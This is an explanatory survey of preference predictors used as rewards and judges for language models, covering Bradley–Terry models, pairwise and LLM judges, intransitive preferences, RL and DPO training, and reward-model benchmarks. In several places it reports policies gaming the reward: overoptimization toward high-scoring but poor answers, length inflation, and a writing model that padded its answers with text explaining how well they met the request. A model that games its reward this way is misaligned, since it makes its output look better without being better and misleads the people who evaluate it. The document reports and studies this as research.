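# How reliable learned preference models are as rewards and judges for language models

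## How a model learns to predict which answer people prefer

A preference predictor is a model that takes a prompt and two candidate answers and estimates which answer people would prefer. Developers use it during training to provide the reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains the language model to increase. They also use it during evaluation to grade answers in place of human raters, who are slow and expensive. In both uses, the predictor must generalize from a limited number of human judgments to answers that no person has judged.

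The technique began outside language, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots and Atari players on goals that nobody could write down as a reward formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, asked which clip was better, and trained a network to predict the choices. The network's output then served as the reward. About 900 choices, made in under an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the method to text, with people choosing between summaries of the same Reddit post. By 2022 the method was being used to train general-purpose assistants, including OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and the Anthropic assistants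 that Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### One comparison

In their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One language model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another says it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and adds that such things change and a recent source is worth checking. The person prefers the second answer. The dataset stores this as a triple of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. The triple doesn't show whether the person liked the correct name, the caution or just the longer reply.

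Bai and colleagues collected their triples through conversation. A crowdworker typed a message, saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two. The data grew to about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but the team used these ratings only to discard comparisons where the replies seemed nearly equal, and weighted the rest equally. Christiano and colleagues kept ties, counting each as half a vote for each option. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking.

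Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. In a test without human raters, they also fitted the predictor to either comparisons or the task's true scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the scale of the scores varied so much there, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games. Liu and colleagues point out that judging two answers is also often far easier than writing an ideal one. However, a comparison records only which answer won, not by how much.

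### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from triples to predictions about new pairs, most developers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns every answer *y* to a prompt *x* a hidden score *r(x, y)*, and it makes the chance of preferring one answer depend only on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

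The logistic function σ converts any gap, or margin, into a probability. A margin of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings use the same principle, and Bai and colleagues report that one point of predictor score corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the following loss, averaged over the dataset, where *w* marks the winner and *l* the loser:

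$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the predictor scores answer A one point above answer B. If the person chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chose B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. A label that contradicts the prediction therefore pulls harder on the scores than one that agrees, but the predictor does not end up chasing every dissenter. Say 73 people out of 100 choose A. With a margin of 1 the average loss is 0.58. Widening the margin to 2 would raise it to 0.67, and closing it to 0 would raise it to 0.69. The loss bottoms out where the predicted share equals the actual share, which is why anyone can hope to read a margin as a probability. (Whether trained predictors live up to this is the question of calibration, which comes later.)

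In practice, researchers have adjusted the basic method. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all its comparisons into one dataset, the predictor overfitted after a single pass, because the same answer appeared in different pairs. Processing all the comparisons from one prompt together fixed this. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so their predictor never gave a choice a probability above 95%.

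Giving each answer a single score limits which preferences the model can represent. If A scores one point above B and B scores one point above C, A must score two points above C. A model that predicts people will prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time must therefore predict that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time, whatever people think of A and C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways people's preferences can break this rule. They can run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) when different qualities decide different comparisons. Raters can also want different things, and pairwise choices alone do not reveal the separate groups.

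*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model implies, enough to turn a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. This is probably because near-copies differ in only a few details, so those details decide the vote. Arena scores whole chatbots, whereas a reward model scores single answers, so Bakshi and colleagues extend the finding to reward models only as a hypothesis. It seems plausible enough to check, since many training pairs consist of two samples from one model.

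Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when the Bradley–Terry assumption fails, training still moves toward the closest set of preferences the model can express. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and pairs that appear more often in the data count more. They also show that the model fits exactly if, for each prompt, the winners come from one source and the losers come independently from another. A developer can meet this condition by synthesizing pairs with a "good" and a "bad" generator, but human choices between two samples are not guaranteed to meet it.

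### Scores have no fixed zero

The loss contains only margins, so the scores themselves float. Take two answers with scores of 2.3 and 1.3 and add 100 to both. The margin is still 1 and the predicted preference is still 73%. The added amount can even differ from prompt to prompt. For any function *s(x)* of the prompt alone,

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+s(x)] - [r(x,y_2)+s(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

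Comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot determine *s(x)*, however many are collected. Scores of 7 for a cooking answer and 4 for a tax answer therefore do not show that the cooking answer is better. Developers often set the zero point by convention. The InstructGPT team, for instance, shifted its scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0. That shift is the same for all prompts, so it does not determine how *s(x)* differs between them.

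*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) includes a proof that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by a term *s(x)*, which depends on the prompt but not the answer. The policy is the language model in training, and the proof assumes the usual objective, which penalizes drift from the starting model. The term does cause trouble when someone wants to measure how sure a reward model is. Several trained copies of the model can disagree widely about an answer's score and still agree on every preference, as Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*.

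### Why one comparison per answer can be enough

Preference datasets seem to contain too few comparisons for the Bradley–Terry model to work. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that each chatbot in the Arena had played more than 26,000 matches on average. An answer in a preference dataset is typically compared with only one other answer, once. N answers therefore yield N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N.

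A reward model learns a single function from the features of a prompt and answer to a score, instead of estimating each answer's score separately. A comparison between two explanations of fractions therefore also carries information about a third. Sports analysts do much the same when they rate a new team from its roster before it has played. Sun and colleagues study a standard neural network that takes as input a fixed embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. They prove that the error in the predicted preferences shrinks as comparisons accumulate, if the true score varies smoothly enough with the embedding and training gets close enough to the best fit.

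The guarantee holds only on average over pairs like those in the training data, and it does not cover retraining the whole language model, embedding included, as developers usually do. It is also weaker for score margins than for probabilities when one answer is almost sure to win, because probabilities of 97% and 99% are close but correspond to margins that differ by more than a full point. For that reason, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers of fairly similar quality.

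They also argue that accurate probabilities are often unnecessary. Someone who samples many answers and keeps the top-scoring one needs only the correct order, which any strictly increasing transformation of the true score preserves. An ordinary classifier is therefore enough. It takes each answer alone and predicts whether that answer won its comparison, and its log-odds become the score. Across more than 12,000 runs, in which each predictor picked the best of 500 answers, classifiers generally beat Bradley–Terry models, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. An existing reward model replaced human raters in all the runs, so wrong labels were clearly defined, which is often not the case with people.

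Ranking answers correctly is not enough when the size of the score difference matters. If a training algorithm weighs the reward against a penalty, doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty. A rule such as "accept the verdict only above 80%" requires probabilities that match how often the verdicts are correct.

### Three forms of predictor

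The model described so far, with one score per answer, is a pointwise reward model. Two other forms are in wide use.

| Form | Reads | Outputs | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise reward model | Prompt and one answer | A score; the margin between two scores gives the preference | One pass through the network per answer |
| Pairwise preference model | Prompt and both answers together | One preference score for the pair | One pass per pair: 45 passes to compare 10 answers in every pairing |
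| LLM judge | Prompt, instructions and usually both answers | Text that contains a verdict | One pass per generated token, often hundreds per pair |

Developers usually build the first two from a pretrained language model, replacing the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a number. A pairwise model uses the same training loss, with its single output in place of the margin. It need not follow the one-score rule, so it can represent circular preferences, and it has no free constant. The order of the two answers may affect its output, so Xu and colleagues train theirs on every pair in both orders.

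An LLM judge is a language model that states which answer is better, often after some written reasoning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) established the usual method. Its judges, including GPT-4, received a question, two answers and instructions to pick one or declare a tie. They could also grade a single answer, though such grades are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. The order of the answers strongly affected the verdicts. When the researchers swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%. Those models are long out of date, but evaluators still run each pair in both orders as a precaution, as in *LegalRewardBench* (2026). The written reasoning is the main expense. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, report that one judge generated about 900 tokens per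 comparison on one benchmark and 1,100 on another, while the fast version of their own model generates a single token.

Many LLM judges are given instructions in a prompt but no training on a comparison dataset for the job. GPT-4 in the 2023 experiments, for example, was a general-purpose chatbot that had not been fitted to predict those raters' choices. Other judges are trained on comparisons, and papers do not always separate the two kinds. *LegalRewardBench* does, but the main results table in *CAMEL* groups the prompted GPT-4o with RM-R1, a model trained to judge. The difference affects what a finding can mean. The claim that accuracy drops on pairs unlike the training comparisons is clear for a fine-tuned predictor, but it does not apply to a prompted judge because there are no training comparisons to measure against.

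A predictor's form affects how well it ranks answers, even when the training data are the same. *RRC* (2026) reports training a scalar and a generative predictor from the same small Llama model on the same comparisons. The generative predictor ranked answers significantly better, but using its verdict probabilities as the reward brought only marginal gains.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A predictor can be unsure about a pair because people are divided, or because its training data hold too little that resembles the pair.

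Researchers call the first kind aleatoric uncertainty. One prompt in the 2023 judge experiments is to write an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. If readers split evenly between a funny answer and one full of practical detail, the correct prediction is 50%, and another million comparisons would not change that.

The second kind is epistemic uncertainty, which more data of the right sort would reduce. Bai and colleagues give a possible example. A user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The other is fluent but contains false numbers, including a total of 270 electors when there are 538. The predictors scored the fluent answer much higher. People had written both answers, whereas the training comparisons contained only text from language models, and Bai and colleagues suspect that this mismatch caused the error.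 But their crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with web links that did not work, so the predictors may also have learned from the labels to favor polish, which more labels of the same kind would not correct.

The election pair also shows that epistemic uncertainty doesn't always show up in the predicted probability. The predictors had little relevant data for that pair but still output a confident preference, whereas a good predictor outputs something near 50% on the Hawaii pair.

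## Turning predicted preferences into rewards and verdicts

How much a wrong prediction matters depends on how developers use it. They use preference predictors to reward a language model during reinforcement learning, pick the best of several answers, label pairs for direct preference training, and compare whole systems.

### A scalar reward with a KL penalty

In the standard method, the policy writes an answer to a prompt, a pointwise reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Training aims to maximize

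$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started as, and the second term is the KL divergence between their outputs. The constant β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. Without that penalty, the policy can drift toward answers that score well but are not good, which researchers call overoptimization.

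The best policy for this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give two answers, and one scores a point higher. With β = 1, the best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often. With β = 0.1, it does so about 22,000 times as often. Exaggerated margins between scores therefore have the same effect as too small a penalty.

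### Picking answers and labelling pairs

Best-of-N selection does not change the model's weights. The model samples N answers, say 16, and the developer keeps the one the predictor ranks highest. A pointwise reward model needs 16 passes, one per answer. A pairwise model does not rank all the answers directly, so the developer has to build a ranking, for example by counting each answer's wins across all 120 pairs. A knockout tournament needs only 15 comparisons, but a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer.

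Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reinforcement learning step. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy so that the policy's own probabilities stand in for the reward, and puts the result into the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

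Each training step makes the winning answer more likely relative to the losing one. People can label the pairs, but developers often sample new answers and have a predictor label them. In one such method, described in *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge scores each answer against a checklist, and DPO then trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt.

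The loss uses only which response won, so a verdict the predictor gave with 51% probability counts as much as one it gave with 99%. Choosing the extremes is a crude workaround. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, whose method uses a different loss, also train only on the pairs with the largest gaps. They found that this improved the final model, and they interpret it as filtering out pairs on which the judge was not confident.

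### Grading systems by win rate

Evaluators also use predictors to rank whole models. *ELSPR* (2025) names VicunaEval, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard as examples of the usual design, in which an LLM judge compares different models' answers to the same questions. AlpacaEval compares every model with a fixed baseline, GPT-4-Turbo, and ranks the models by the share of comparisons they win. Averaging over many questions mostly cancels random errors but does not remove a consistent bias. Since judges tend to favor long answers, AlpacaEval also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were similar in length.

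Using a fixed baseline reduces the number of comparisons, but it assumes that the model with the higher win rate against the baseline would also beat the other model directly. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on 20 models and found that the ranking changed with the baseline. When they instead compared every pair of models and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. This small gain required ten times as many pairings, 190 instead of 19. To reduce that number, they propose a tournament that matches each new model against opponents of similar strength and needs about 5 pairings to place a model among 20.

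### Training from pairwise differences alone

A pairwise preference model does not give each answer its own score, but several widely used reinforcement learning algorithms need only the differences between scores. Xu, Lu and colleagues show this for REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO).

For each prompt, the policy samples K answers. Training then lowers the following loss (with the KL penalty added):

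$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} A_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

The advantage $A_i$ measures how much better answer *i* is than expected. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. RLOO takes the average score of the other answers as the expectation:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

The sum has K − 1 terms, so $r_i$ can move inside it as the average of K − 1 copies of itself:

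$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} (r_i - r_j)$$

Only differences remain, and a pairwise model predicts exactly those. Writing *d(i, j)* for its output on answers *i* and *j*, the advantage is the average of an answer's predicted differences from the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d(i,j)$$

GRPO, a common alternative, subtracts the average of the whole group instead, which only rescales the result. It then divides by the group's standard deviation. This gives every group the same spread, so a group of nearly tied responses can change the policy as much as a group with clear differences.

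Take three answers with d(1,2) = 1, d(1,3) = 2 and d(2,3) = 0.5. The last column shows what happens if the model gets the comparison of answers 1 and 3 backwards, so that d(1,3) = −2.

| Answer | Advantage | Advantage with d(1,3) reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5 | (1 − 2) / 2 = −0.5 |
| 2 | (−1 + 0.5) / 2 = −0.25 | (−1 + 0.5) / 2 = −0.25 |
| 3 | (−2 − 0.5) / 2 = −1.25 | (2 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.75 |

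One wrong comparison swaps the best and worst answers, and training now discourages the answer it should encourage most. In general, reversing a difference of size *d* moves two advantages by 2*d*/(K − 1) each. That is 2 points here, but only 0.27 points in a group of 16. Larger groups therefore dilute a single error, and confident errors do more damage than hesitant ones. (Xu, Lu and colleagues go on to send the uncertain pairs to a stronger judge.)

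The original three differences also cannot come from a single score for each answer. If they did, d(1,3) would equal d(1,2) + d(2,3), but 1 + 0.5 is not 2. Averaging the differences gives advantages that, multiplied by 2/3, are the least-squares fit of three scores to those differences: 1, −0.17 and −0.83. These scores imply d(1,2) = 1.17, d(1,3) = 1.83 and d(2,3) = 0.67. RLOO therefore puts even a pairwise model's output on a single scale, although it rebuilds the scale for every group.

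Xu, Lu and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt and ran the pairwise model on all 12 ordered pairs. They combined the results for each pair's two orders so that d(i, j) was the exact opposite of d(j, i). With the pairwise model as the only reward, training on about 20,000 prompts raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's Arena-Hard win rate from 24.5% to 28.1%. This shows that the method works, but not whether it beats a pointwise reward.

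### Preferences that run in a circle

If the comparison in the example above is reversed, the preferences form a circle in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. Such preferences are called intransitive. A group of people can produce them even if every member is consistent. If three people rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute circles to inconsistent rankings on a single criterion and to merging several criteria into one verdict.

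A pointwise model cannot represent a circle, so it gets at least one of the three comparisons wrong and can be at most 67% accurate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*) deliberately built four datasets out of such circles, and Bradley–Terry models reached between 50% and 63% accuracy on them. In practice, how much accuracy a pointwise model loses depends on how common circles are.

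Most measurements of intransitivity concern LLM judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues had two judges compare answers from three models at a time on AlpacaEval questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo gave intransitive verdicts on 4% of the questions when the models differed clearly in strength and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%, whichever models it compared. Choosing each winner by coin flip would give intransitive verdicts 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance on this measure. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) concludes from the wider literature that intransitivity is common, varies between models and tasks, and gets worse with weaker judges.

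Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of each judge's triples were circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), but 33% to 50% of documents contained at least one circular triple. Gupta and Kumar argue that the low averages hide widespread inconsistency, but their results only partly support this. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so if circular triples were scattered at random, a rate of 0.8% would put at least one in about 36% of documents. The judge with that rate, Llama-3.1-70B, had them in 33%. Mistral-Small's results support the argument better. Its 4.1% rate would have put circular triples in about 90% of documents at random, but they were concentrated in half of the documents, and in the worst one 30% of triples were circular.

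Changing the prompt does little to reduce these circles. *ELSPR* notes that earlier work tried six prompt templates with limited improvement. Splitting the judgment into parts helps more. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had a judge compare answers to 100 prompts, either on a whole checklist at once or on one item at a time. Judging one item at a time reduced the circles but did not remove them, and circles became more frequent under both methods as the number of answers grew.

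A single scale loses little if circles are mostly noise on near-ties, because it averages the noise away, but it loses something people care about if circles reflect real trade-offs. For LLM judges, the evidence leans toward noise. Stronger judges produce fewer circles, and GPT-4-Turbo produced most of its circles among models of similar strength. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged its verdicts over all the questions, they found no circles among the 20 models, although the margins between models did not add up. Gupta and Kumar tried ranking methods designed to remove circles, but these did not consistently bring the rankings closer to human ones. All these judges are well behind current models, which may produce even fewer circles. These results don't settle the question for human raters, because disagreement among people can create circles without any noise.

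### Models and training goals that allow circles

The general preference model of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues can represent circles, as a pairwise model can, but with only one pass per answer. Where a reward model places answers on a line, this model places them on circles. In the simplest version, each answer gets an angle θ, and the log-odds of preferring answer *i* to answer *j* are

$$\lambda \sin(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

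If three answers are placed at 0°, 120° and 240° and λ = 1, each beats one of the others 70% of the time and loses to the other 70% of the time. When the angles are close together, the sine of their difference is nearly equal to the difference itself, so the model behaves much like Bradley–Terry. The full version uses several circles and weights them differently for each prompt.

This model was 100% accurate on the four circular datasets. It also beat Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs, scoring 82.3% against 74.9% when both started from a 2-billion-parameter model, and 91.9% against 90.6% at 8 billion. RewardBench does not test for circular preferences, so these gains probably owe more to the model's extra flexibility than to intransitivity.

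The general model's results as a training reward are more doubtful. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained policies with both kinds of predictor, at two sizes and with two algorithms. In all four comparisons, after the last round, the policies trained with the general model had a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval but a lower length-controlled one. They also wrote longer answers, so much of the apparent improvement probably came from length.

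In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) got much better results from the same type of model. They compute a separate advantage for each circle by averaging an answer's differences from the rest of its group, as in the derivation above. They then rescale each set of advantages to the same spread before adding them, so that no single quality, such as length, can dominate. Their policy reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5%, against 41.9% for GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward, and its answers were shorter. The method also adjusts the weights and the KL penalty when one quality starts to take over, so the gain does not show that representing circles helped.

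Another response is to change the goal of training. When every answer loses to some other answer, no answer is best, and "maximize the reward" has no clear meaning. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, instead look for a policy that no other policy can beat:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The last term is the probability that people prefer an answer from π to an answer from π′. The solution is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for the raters' preference. In practice, the policy being trained writes one answer, a mixture of that policy and its starting version writes another, and the pairwise model's preference between them serves as the reward.

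Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with three groups of people. One group prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and the last prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent about everything else. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores answer 1 slightly highest, so maximizing that reward means always giving answer 1. The Nash policy gives answers 1 and 2 each 34% of the time and answer 3 the other 32%. If the shares change to 34%, 33% and 33%, the reward-maximizing policy switches to always giving answer 2, while the Nash policy barely changes. Munos and colleagues consider the mixture better aligned with diverse preferences. It is more stable, but it chooses answers at random instead of matching them to the people who like them.

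Zhang, Yu and colleagues extend this idea to judges that use several criteria. For each prompt, their method, PROSPER, finds the criterion on which the policy currently does worst and trains the policy on it. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 25.3% to 37.6%. Separating the criteria did not help on that benchmark, since a version in which the judge gave one overall verdict reached 38.2%, but it did help on Arena-Hard (49.2% against 44.2%).

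### The cost of comparing every pair

Comparing every pair among K answers to a prompt takes K(K − 1)/2 verdicts, or twice that if each pair is judged in both orders. Zhu and colleagues measured about 1,000 tokens per verdict for one LLM judge. At that rate, judging the 120 pairs in a group of 16 answers once each would take about 120,000 tokens per prompt.

Comparing each answer only with a reference answer takes fewer comparisons, 15 for a group of 16, but each answer's reward then depends on a single verdict. In the earlier example, with answer 2 as the reference, answer 1 gets 1 and answer 3 gets −0.5, and the faulty comparison between answers 1 and 3 never takes place. With answer 1 as the reference, the faulty comparison gives answer 3 a reward of 2, and no other comparison reduces the error.

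The reference also has to be close in quality to the policy's answers. If it is much worse, those answers all win, and the policy gets no training signal about which of them are better. A fixed reference becomes too weak as the policy improves.

### Pairwise rewards for creative writing

Creative writing has no correct answers to check against, so training models to do it depends heavily on predicted preferences. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a writing model at Alibaba using a judge model's pairwise verdicts as the reward. The judge, built from Qwen3-32B-Base, reads two texts, writes criteria that suit the task, critiques both texts and scores each from 0 to 10. They trained the judge on about 10,000 pairs of Chinese texts.

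For each prompt, the policy writes a group of texts, and the algorithm picks one at random as the reference. Every text that scores higher than the reference gets a reward of +1, and the rest get −1. Because the reference comes from the current policy, it improves as the policy does. The reference can still be unusually good or bad, so the algorithm drops prompts with lopsided results. In a group of 16, it keeps a prompt with a 12 to 4 split but drops one with a 13 to 3 split.

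Jia and colleagues compared this with GRPO and a scalar reward model trained on their full set of 200,000 preference pairs. On two in-house sets of writing comparisons, the scalar model was clearly the more accurate predictor, at 64.7% and 62.8% against 57.5% and 54.8% for the pairwise judge. Yet the pairwise judge trained the better writer, at least by the in-house measure:

| Model | In-house writing test | WritingBench |
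|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base, before training | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Trained with the scalar reward | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Trained with pairwise verdicts (Writing-Zero) | 3.84 | 8.29 |

The two tests rank the models in opposite order. Jia and colleagues discount the scalar-trained model's high score on WritingBench, a public benchmark, because they saw its answers turn into gibberish during training. Its answers were also 45% longer than Writing-Zero's and contained about seven times as much text explaining how well they met the request. These are good reasons to discount the score, but the in-house test isn't neutral either, because it is itself a learned reward model.

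Human ratings provide a more direct check, but only for models that started from a version already fine-tuned for writing. On 166 prompts, raters preferred the pairwise-trained model to its starting point 47 times and the starting point 13 times, with 106 ties. Against the scalar-trained model, the pairwise-trained model won 28 times and lost 18, with 120 ties, a gap that chance could easily produce. The experiment also changed both the predictor and the training algorithm, so the advantage may come partly from the ±1 reward, which limits how much the policy can gain from any one text that the judge overrates.

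*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this approach with smaller Qwen3 models. Its judge also writes criteria for each prompt, but each text in a group of six is compared with its own randomly chosen opponent from the group, so one odd reference cannot distort all the rewards. The reward is 2 for a win and −2 for a loss. The 8-billion-parameter model's WritingBench score rose from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100, and the share of its short greetings rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%.

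Wei and colleagues combine pairwise verdicts with penalties for structure and length. A text loses 5 points if it is a long piece written without a plan or a short piece written with one, and up to 5 more if it is the wrong length. A winning text with the wrong structure therefore gets −3, less than the −2 for a losing text with the right structure. They describe the larger models' ability to tell which tasks need a plan as emergent, but the reward trains this ability directly and gives it more weight than the judge's verdict.

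## Benchmark accuracy and what it says about usefulness

In the Writing-Zero experiment, the language model trained with the less accurate of two predictors wrote better. Developers still choose predictors mainly by their accuracy on test pairs, because training a language model with every candidate and asking people to judge the results is slow and expensive. How well accuracy indicates a predictor's usefulness depends on the test pairs and on how the developer will use the predictor.

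### Counting correct verdicts

The usual test uses held-out pairs, which the predictor did not see in training. Each pair has a prompt *x*, a better answer *y⁺* and a worse answer *y⁻*. Accuracy is the share of the *n* pairs on which the predictor scores the better answer higher:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^+) > r(x_i,y_i^-)\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Ai2's *RewardBench*, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, counts wins this way in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

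Guessing scores 50% on pairs but less when there are more wrong answers to reject. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also tests predictors on lists, where the best answer must outscore every other answer. GPT-4o was right on 82% of the helpfulness pairs but only 64% of the lists. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, also scores complete rankings. One 7-billion-parameter reward model was right on 61% of the pairs, picked the best of four reports 52% of the time and put all four in the correct order 24% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, 25% and 4%, so the 24% is arguably the most impressive result.

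A model's rank can also depend on how ties are counted. *IsoVRBench* (2026) compares nine reward models for video, some of which often produce ties. Six of the nine change rank depending on whether ties count as errors or are excluded. One model, which produced ties on 21% of pairs, moves from seventh place to second when ties are excluded.

### What the test pairs need

Accuracy means little if the labels are wrong. The first *RewardBench* therefore includes pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug or a false statement. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to label a wider range of everyday requests. When they asked people to judge 200 pairs, the human verdicts matched GPT-4's on 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs. A predictor that agreed perfectly with those people would therefore have lost about a quarter of the points. (People also disagree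 with each other, which limits accuracy on any set of human votes.)

The wrong answers should also resemble the mistakes a policy makes in training. If the good answers come from a strong model and the bad ones from a weak model, a predictor can succeed by recognizing the stronger model's style. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid this in one half of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, by sampling 32 answers from the same model to each of 2,555 questions with checkable answers. They dropped most questions that the model nearly always got right or wrong. A baseline that judged answers by verbosity scored 46% on the resulting pairs, so length alone does not identify the correct answer. The other half of the benchmark consists of 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena.

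Finally, the prompts must be new to the predictor. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes a popular training set of about 80,000 pairs from the developer Skywork. The set's second version leaves out 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts, so a predictor trained on the first version had in effect been trained on part of the test.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The last two columns give the percentage accuracy of a pointwise reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

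| Domain | Prompts | The right answer... | Skywork | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | contains no factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Math | 183 | reaches the correct result | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | declines a request it should decline | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | addresses the question the user asked | 98.4 | 80.5 |
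| Ties | 102 | is one of several correct answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Malik and colleagues used a different method to produce the wrong answers in each domain. For Focus, a language model slightly rewrote the prompt, so the wrong answers are good answers to a different question. For example, one prompt is about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and one of its wrong answers discusses the environmental effects. For instruction following, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model, because otherwise a good answer that broke the prompt's rule might be compared with a poor one that obeyed it.

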